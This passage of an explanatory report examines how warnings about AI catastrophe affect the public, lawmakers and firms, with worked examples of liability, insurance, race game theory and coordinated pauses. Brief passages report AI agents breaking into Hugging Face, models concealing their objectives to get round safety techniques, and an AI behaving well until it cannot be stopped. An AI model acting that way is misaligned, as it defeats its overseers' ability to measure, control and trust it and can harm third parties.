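| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a warning, made people more likely to want intervention but no more willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements but do not show that warnings have the same effect.

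People were also far less likely to sign a petition than to say they would. Across all groups, almost 43 per cent said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did so on Change.org after getting a link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether the warning affected who signed.

About two months later, they questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. With roughly 750 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of up to about five points. The follow-up would therefore probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had fully lasted, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. An American election and the fall of the German government also took place between the two surveys. None of the other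 studies of AI warnings described here questioned participants again later, so there is no good evidence that a single warning has a lasting effect.

In future experiments, researchers may learn little by asking about general support for regulation, which is already high. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. Researchers would learn more by giving participants some money and recording how much they donated, or by counting the messages they sent to representatives. Changes in how people vote are harder to study, because researchers would need to follow participants until an election and rely on how they said they had voted.

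### Lawmakers and messengers

Lawmakers have more power to act on a warning than most survey participants do. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some offices received expert information about AI policy, others received a story, and others received only basic information about the think tank. According to The Living Library, one story was about competition with China and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

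Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the fact sheet or story, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent over the basic email, and stories increased it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the basic email, about 13 would have responded to each of the other two. Messages about ethical harm did as well as those about the economy, and the researchers add on LSE Blogs (2024) that this was true regardless of party.

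The experiment measured real behaviour, and the offices had no reason to please a researcher. But clicking on a link takes only a few seconds, and an assistant rather than the lawmaker may have clicked. The experiment shows how to get a lawmaker's office to look at something about AI, which is part of the first step, being heard. It does not show whether anyone believed the message or changed a vote, and the messages were not about catastrophe.

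There is less evidence on who should deliver a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory's material included clips of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but the two said different things, so the clips can't isolate the effect of the speaker. Campaigners are trying new messengers anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an eight-week fellowship that required experienced online creators to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's effects on society, including automation and catastrophe. Viewing figures would show only how many people the creators reached. To find out whether they persuade anyone, researchers could have a creator, a scientist and a company head read the same script to randomly chosen audiences.

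A warning about AI can also unintentionally encourage people to build it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) suggests that investors and entrepreneurs may hear "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict rules" and remember only the first half. Its example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the longest-standing advocates of slowing down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. It does not measure how often this happens. Surveys of the public would miss this effect, even though a few founders could matter more than thousands of slightly more worried readers.

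### Fear and a step to take

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly messages about health. In a small 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. The more frightening booklets made students more favourable to vaccination but did not clearly make them more likely to get a shot. Practical instructions, including a campus map with the health centre marked, made a much larger difference. About 28 per cent of students who received a warning with these instructions got a shot, compared with 3 per cent of those who received only a warning.

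According to Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, a theory from the 1990s, people who feel threatened by something consider whether they can do anything about it. If they know of a step they can take and think it will help, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

The evidence supports the first half of this theory better than the second. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was about twice as large when the message included a workable step, but messages without one still had some effect and did not generally backfire. But in 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had analysed the six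 experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and also measured behaviour, and found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when people had an effective response.

Most warnings about AI catastrophe give ordinary people no comparable step. A tetanus shot protects a student whatever anyone else does, but nobody can protect themselves alone from humanity losing control of AI. The 2023 extinction statement proposed no measures, and the pause letter called on AI laboratories to act. A worried reader can sign a statement or write to a politician, but may doubt that either will help. In a survey by Ohio State University's IDEA (2025), 40 per cent of people did not think members of Congress care, and 47 per cent of those who had never contacted their representatives thought doing so was too difficult or took too much time.

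Campaigners could make it easier to write to a legislator by providing a draft letter and naming a particular bill, but they would also need to persuade people that letters work. Evidence that earlier letters had changed a legislator's vote would help more than a more frightening account of the danger.

Some warnings name steps that officials can take but citizens cannot, such as tests for frontier models. Researchers could use Schiff and Schiff's method to study whether naming such steps affects how officials respond. They could send some legislative offices a warning alone and others the same warning with a draft bill, then count how many legislators in each group sponsored legislation.

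## Why a firm may underweight risks it believes in

Unlike most worried citizens, the executives of a frontier developer can delay a model, test it for longer or spend more on safety research. But even a company with no competitors could believe a warning and still take too few precautions, because most of the harm would fall on people outside it.

### Who pays for a disaster

In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 30 per cent of the document is about risks, but Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the harms appear there as possible costs to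 Anthropic. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this doesn't mean that the company is indifferent to everyone else, but it illustrates which losses a company counts when it works out whether a precaution pays for itself.

Suppose that delaying a new model would cost a company $2 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The delay would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm (0.5 per cent of $1 trillion), so society would gain $3 billion overall. But if the company has only $100 billion to lose, the delay would save it an expected $0.5 billion, leaving it $1.5 billion worse off. An executive who believes these numbers and thinks only of the company will release the model on time.

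Part of the gap between the company's interests and society's is an externality. If victims cannot sue, a company that causes a disaster may lose little more than some of its customers. Courts can narrow the gap by making the company compensate victims, but it cannot pay more than it owns, so any harm beyond that costs it nothing. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might do. The table shows how the decision in the example depends on how much the company could lose.

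| Most the company can lose | Expected loss it avoids by delaying | Result for the company after paying $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| $400 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | +$3 billion |

A cost of $2 billion is realistic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay cost the company a quarter of its sales in that time, it would lose about $2 billion of revenue.

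The largest developers now have more than $400 billion to lose. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion after it went public in November. In the example, a company of that size would delay even if it cared only about its shareholders. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also doubts that limited assets are the main problem for the biggest companies. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay $20 billion in damages, while many start-ups could not.

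But the catastrophes in the warnings would do far more than $1 trillion of harm. American regulators have commonly valued preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a disaster that killed ten million people would do over $100 trillion of harm, many times what any company is worth. Victims might not collect even the company's full market value, because it depends on future profits that the disaster would probably wipe out.

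Executives and their families would die in a human extinction, which gives executives a reason for caution that doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. That reason must carry some weight, but an executive who considers only their own family still leaves out almost all of the eight billion people at risk.

Companies have much stronger commercial reasons to prevent accidents that hurt their customers than to prevent rare catastrophes. Chatbots sometimes make things up, for example, and developers work on this problem without any law requiring it because solving it would win them business. Trout argues that preventing rare catastrophes brings no clear or reliable advantage in the market. A company can therefore spend heavily on what it calls safety and still neglect catastrophic risk.

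Trout's evidence that companies neglect safety is weaker than the theory. It includes press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be given higher priority. The survey measured what researchers wanted, so it can't show how much companies spend on safety or how much would be enough.

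### Liability, insurance and fines

Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it was careless. Trout notes that, in practice, courts judge carelessness by comparing a company's conduct with its industry's best practices. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. Most risk management is still voluntary, they add, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of it. Developers are therefore largely writing the standards by which a court would judge them.

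Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it has been. Trout favours this rule for a narrow set of catastrophes. In the example, the rule would ensure that the company stood to lose its $100 billion, but it could not make the company lose more than that.

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay a premium every year, before any disaster happens, and an insurer may charge less if it can see that the company takes good precautions. There is some evidence that this works in other industries. Texas tightened its rules to make it harder for oil and gas producers to escape the cost of environmental damage by going bankrupt. In a 2019 study, the economist Judson Boomhower found that small producers then did substantially less damage.

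Companies cannot buy enough insurance to cover an AI catastrophe. Trout estimates that no company can get more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, and that American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion against every risk they insure. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the example, $20 billion of cover would raise the company's expected saving from $0.5 billion to at most $0.6 billion, while the delay would still cost $2 billion.

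Trout thinks insurers could be more useful as inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and sets its premiums partly by what the inspectors find. Trout wants governments to require a few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, and to forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Otherwise the biggest companies would insure themselves, and no outsider would examine their work. Ideally the developers would jointly own the insurer, which could borrow their engineers and pay for safety research that helped all of them.

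This plan depends on insurers understanding a danger for which they have almost no data. Trout finds their record mixed. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 2001 attacks and the long business closures during the pandemic took them by surprise. Trout also accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should help to prevent it. That is plausible for cyberattacks, but less so for an AI system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, but the company did not fund the research.

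A fine imposed after a disaster has the same limit as liability, since a bankrupt company cannot pay it. Regulators can avoid this limit by fining companies for skipping precautions instead. In the example, any fine above $1.5 billion for releasing the model early would make waiting cheaper. If regulators caught only half of the offenders, the fine would need to exceed $3 billion.

Existing penalties can be much smaller. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic brings in that much revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. To set a fine large enough to change the decision, a regulator would have to know that the delay was worthwhile, and most of the people who could judge that work for the developers.

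### Investors and distant profits

Many people blame this kind of neglect on investors who want quick results. The best-known evidence is a survey of 401 finance executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, published in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed some value. To keep earnings smooth, 78 per cent would give up long-term value, though most of them only a little.

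The executives were describing what they would do, and the survey was not about safety. But safety research resembles the spending they were most willing to cut, since it costs money now and its benefits are hard to see later.

There is also good evidence that investors reward companies for spending on distant profits. In 1990 Su Han Chan, John Martin and John Kensinger published a study of 95 announcements by companies planning to spend more on research and development. Share prices rose on average, even when a company's earnings had fallen. The rise occurred among high-technology companies, while the shares of low-technology ones tended to fall.

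Investment in AI is a much larger example. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Within weeks, investors were buying its shares at a price that valued the company at roughly 15 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. People who cared only about next quarter's earnings would not have paid so much.

Patient investors do not remove the externality, however. An investor who looks ten years ahead counts ten years of the company's profits, but counts harm to other people only if the company has to pay for it. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called rogue AI a real investment risk, one that could hurt shareholders through legal liability or tighter regulation. Expecting large profits can make a company hurry, because each month of delay costs it more, or make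 it more cautious, because it has more to lose in a disaster.

Listed companies face more direct pressure. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if staff make safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. In the one recent case, Anthropic's shares instead rose when it announced a six-week delay in November, but one case involving a short delay is weak evidence against his prediction.

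Anthropic's founders also have some protection from impatient shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that a special class of shares will let them largely run the company indefinitely. He also thinks the company played down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it will not slow down unless its rivals do.

Anthropic's legal form protects the public less than it may seem to. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must have directors who balance shareholders' interests against a social mission, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. A separate trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but all seven founders can dissolve it if they agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Tallarita worries that founders and employees could do this during a dispute over whether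 a model was safe to release.

### Staff shares and signed contracts

Employees also have a great deal of money at stake. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, or $44 million each on average. Holdings vary widely, and *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires were set to have $100 million or more. A safety decision that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost the average employee about $440,000.

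The money is a strong motive, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgement has changed. People who already have $44 million can afford to resign or to argue with their managers, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Fore writes in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before the mission. Fore adds that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, but candidates can easily guess the right answer.

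Contracts may limit a company's freedom more than shareholders do. Anthropic disclosed in its November filing that it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue over the same period would be about $68 billion.

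A company that rents computers by the month can stop paying for some of them during a pause, but one that has signed for many years has to keep paying while revenue from its next model is delayed. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Long contracts therefore save money but make it more expensive to slow down. A company with long contracts could still slow down and use the computers to serve existing customers or do safety research.

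Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised $81 billion by selling shares. Its net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The company could pay for a delay of several months, so if it decides against one, lack of money will not be the reason.

A small start-up that has to raise money every year or two may need a new model to show investors, and Trout thinks the pressure to increase revenue quickly is strongest in such companies. Evidence from the airline industry suggests that financial pressure could affect safety. In a 1990 study, the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable American carriers tended to have more accidents, particularly among the smaller ones.

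### What happens to warnings inside a company

Managers often change jobs before a rare disaster can test their decisions. Suppose a manager runs a team for five years, and cutting its safety work creates a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year. There is a 95 per cent chance that no disaster will happen in that time, and the manager will seem to have saved money without doing any harm. John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies and whom Trout quotes, concludes that this makes it difficult to hold people in organisations accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

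A long run of luck can also change what people believe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, starting in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttles kept coming back safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat some damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

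The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the engineers' own managers then overruled them.

Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to stay on schedule. She found that they largely followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. The executive in the worked example, by contrast, knows the odds and accepts them. Greater liability might change the executive's decision, but it would have much less effect on people who sincerely think the risk is small.

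AI developers could make the same mistake if they released one model after another that behaved oddly in tests but did no serious harm. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. Reporting such a problem does not rule out the mistake, because the shuttle engineers had also noticed and recorded the damage to the seals. Vaughan could reconstruct their reasoning because a presidential commission had investigated the accident and made its evidence public. Outsiders have no comparable records from a frontier developer, so they cannot tell whether its staff have become too used to warning signs.

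Employees who see a problem may not feel free to discuss it outside the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed this, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

The thirteen people who signed the "right to warn" letter the following month asked companies to end such terms and to provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. They also wanted companies to accept open criticism, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these mainly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

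California's legislators granted part of this request in SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and some people within the company, but not to journalists. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but this does not help someone worried about a danger that is legal.

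It will be hard to tell from the number of reports how well these rules work, since a low number could mean that there are few problems or that staff are afraid to report them. Many employees are willing to speak publicly about the danger in general, as 1,200 did by signing the July 2026 letter. They didn't have to reveal anything confidential to do so, but an employee who reports a flaw in a particular model usually does.

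## Why rivals keep racing when each would prefer to slow down

A company that delays a model to make it safer bears the full burden of the delay, but its rivals share the benefit because a catastrophe would hit them too. Each company therefore does best by benefiting from its rivals' precautions without taking its own, which economists call free riding. If every company tries to free ride, nobody takes the precautions. Even a company without rivals has reasons to take too few precautions, and this collective action problem adds to them.

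How hard the problem is to solve depends partly on how much each company fears a disaster, as a small example shows.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 10, and each can race or go slowly. If they move at the same speed, they split the prize evenly. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. The chance of a disaster is 5 per cent if both go slowly, 20 per cent if only one races and 25 per cent if both race. In a disaster, neither firm gets any of the prize, and each loses L. If p is the chance of disaster, a firm's expected payoff is (1 − p) × its share − p × L.

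If L is 10, two firms that both go slowly can each expect 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 10, or 4.25. A firm that races while the other goes slowly can expect 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 10, or 5.2. The table gives a firm's payoff in every case, for three sizes of loss.

| Loss from a disaster (L) | Both go slowly | It races, the other goes slowly | It goes slowly, the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.25 | 5.2 | −1.2 | 1.25 |
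| 30 | 3.25 | 1.2 | −5.2 | −3.75 |
| 70 | 1.25 | −6.8 | −13.2 | −13.75 |

When L is 10, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings it 5.2 instead of 4.25 against a slow rival, and 1.25 instead of −1.2 against a racing one. Both firms therefore race and get 1.25 each, although they would get 4.25 each if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down would not solve it, because each firm would gain by breaking the promise. The firms would need a penalty for cheating, and in this example any penalty above 0.95 would be enough.

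When L is 30, each firm prefers to go slowly if the other does, but to race if the other races. This is called an assurance game. A firm should go slowly if it thinks there is more than about a 41 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold falls as the firm has more to lose, from 78 per cent when L is 20 to 8 per cent when L is 50.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when L passes about 16. Once L passes 59, as when it is 70, going slowly is better whatever the other firm does.

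Believing a warning can therefore change rivals' incentives. If two firms come to think they would lose 30 in a disaster instead of 10, they no longer need anyone to force them to slow down, though they still need to trust each other. But both have to believe the warning. If one still puts its loss at 10, it will race, and the other will then race too, even if it puts its own loss at 30.

A firm that puts its loss at 70 would slow down even if its rival kept racing, but this would cut the chance of disaster only from 25 to 20 per cent, because one racing firm is enough to create most of the danger. The rival would get 9 of the prize and also benefit from the lower risk.

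L is only what the firm itself would lose, so its managers can believe that a disaster would kill millions of people and still act as if L were 10.

### Cutting safety to win

There are more than two real developers, and each can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

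Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The team keeps cutting until the gain per unit of safety, s × e/μ, equals the loss, 1/n. It therefore settles on s = μ/(e × n), or on full safety if that comes to more than 1.

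The model becomes more dangerous if the teams know how capable they all are. The leading team can then take only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so it cuts safety most when the race is close. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
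| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |

Frontier developers can test each other's released models, so they are probably closer to the right-hand column. The danger is lower when μ is large, because winning then depends more on skill than on taking risks.

A believable warning would help in this model too. Enmity measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, and teams with lower enmity take more care. A team's enmity falls if it starts to think a disaster would be worse, and rises if it starts to think its rival is wicked. But the teams can neither decide to build nothing nor make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race.

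### When a worse disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players, which could be countries, are competing to deploy AGI first. The one that does so pays a cost, I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the leader gets its full value, V, while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise both players suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

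- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The difference is πV − I, and a player will rush to deploy whenever this is positive, however terrible the disaster would be.

If π is 0.8 and I is 10, each player wants to lead once V passes 12.5. But if D is 100, the leader can expect to come out ahead only when V passes 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a V of 30, for example, the leader can expect to lose 6 and the follower 20. Both players would rather lead than follow, although they would lose nothing if neither deployed. If D rises to 1,000, each player still wants to lead once V passes 12.5, but the region extends to 262.5.

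Unlike the two-firm game, Tan's model assumes that a player cannot make a disaster less likely by holding back, because its rival would deploy just as soon and just as unsafely. In the two-firm game, a firm that goes slowly lowers the chance of disaster from 20 to 5 per cent if its rival is slow too, and from 25 to 20 per cent if its rival races. If the chance were 20 per cent whether one firm raced or both did, racing would be the best reply to a racing rival for any L, but the two firms could still agree to go slowly together. Tan leaves that possibility out by starting when the race is already under way, and cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that starts earlier. In their model, the players can cooperate if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

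Tan's assumption fits a final sprint, when a rival is about to deploy regardless of what anyone else does, but it fits less well when rivals are still deciding how much to test. Even in Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, so both players would be safer if both waited.

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country that does not strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. With AGI, a country that waits may still be destroyed by its rival's mistake.

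Fear can speed up the race if players think they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a player believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. If the size of the disaster, D, is 100, deploying first reduces the player's expected loss by 10, which is enough to cover the whole cost of deploying. Tan calls this a "saviour premium", and it grows with D. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Tan suggests that Elon Musk reasoned like this when he launched xAI to counter companies whose AI he considered misaligned.

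Sharing the prize would weaken the motive to be first. In the example where D is 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower is sure to receive 40 per cent of the value of a safe AI. But someone would have to enforce that payment against a winner who might by then be very powerful.

### How people play a race

These models show what calculating players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they play for money. Each of the 338 people in the main analysis acted as a company with one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

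Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

People chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. They were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

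The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. In one analysis, people's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if their rival had just done so, a difference equivalent to raising a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

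The claim in the paper's title has little support. When both players had just chosen Safe, people who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was, if anything, reversed.

The results suggest that many people will take a large personal risk to win a race. They don't show that competition makes people less careful, because everyone in the experiment had a rival. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a slowdown.

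### Safety policies that depend on competitors

AI companies' safety policies take account of what their rivals do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

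The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when a rival has already created most of the danger. In the two-firm game, the second firm to race adds only five percentage points to the risk. The conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards, but the least careful developer still sets that limit.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and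 the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this scenario has not happened yet.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow its industry recommendations only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections if they were more effective and cost about the same.

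There is a good argument for promising to stop only if rivals do. The condition gives them a reason to stop too, whereas an unconditional promise would let them free ride. But a conditional promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals act, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company is waiting for assurance or using them as an excuse to continue. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge also gave its rivals one less reason to expect it to stop.

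Companies sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. These pauses show that competition leaves companies some choice. But both were limited, and the break-in had exposed a danger to OpenAI itself, so they don't show that a company would make a long sacrifice for everyone else's benefit.

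### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier developers asked for tools to slow AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by 4 August (Gottheimer, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Mowshowitz reproduces figures from the day of publication suggesting that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. He noted that xAI, part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. If one company determined to race can keep the others racing, a single company's absence could matter more than hundreds of extra signatures from the rest.

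Leo Gao of OpenAI said he signed the letter because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies would prefer a shared slowdown to a race. It doesn't show whether they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because people in either would want to sign. The difference would appear only after the slowdown began, when companies in a prisoner's dilemma would each try to cheat and somebody would have to punish them. In an assurance game, reliable information that the others were also slowing down would be enough to keep each company from racing.

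Anthropic has described itself as a player in an assurance game. In June it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. A company that secretly planned to keep racing would have reason to write this too, since it would gain if its rivals slowed down.

People also disagree about who should go first. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. In July, the employees asked the American government to support an international effort. In September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately,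 with independent checks (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their reason was that AI was likely to move faster than government could.

A few days later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a blog post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

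### Whether companies may agree to pause

The agreement the state legislators want might break federal law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

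The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how it is arranged. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be safer, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

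A pause is more likely to work if the companies commit to it, notify each other, allow inspections and punish cheating. But these features would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

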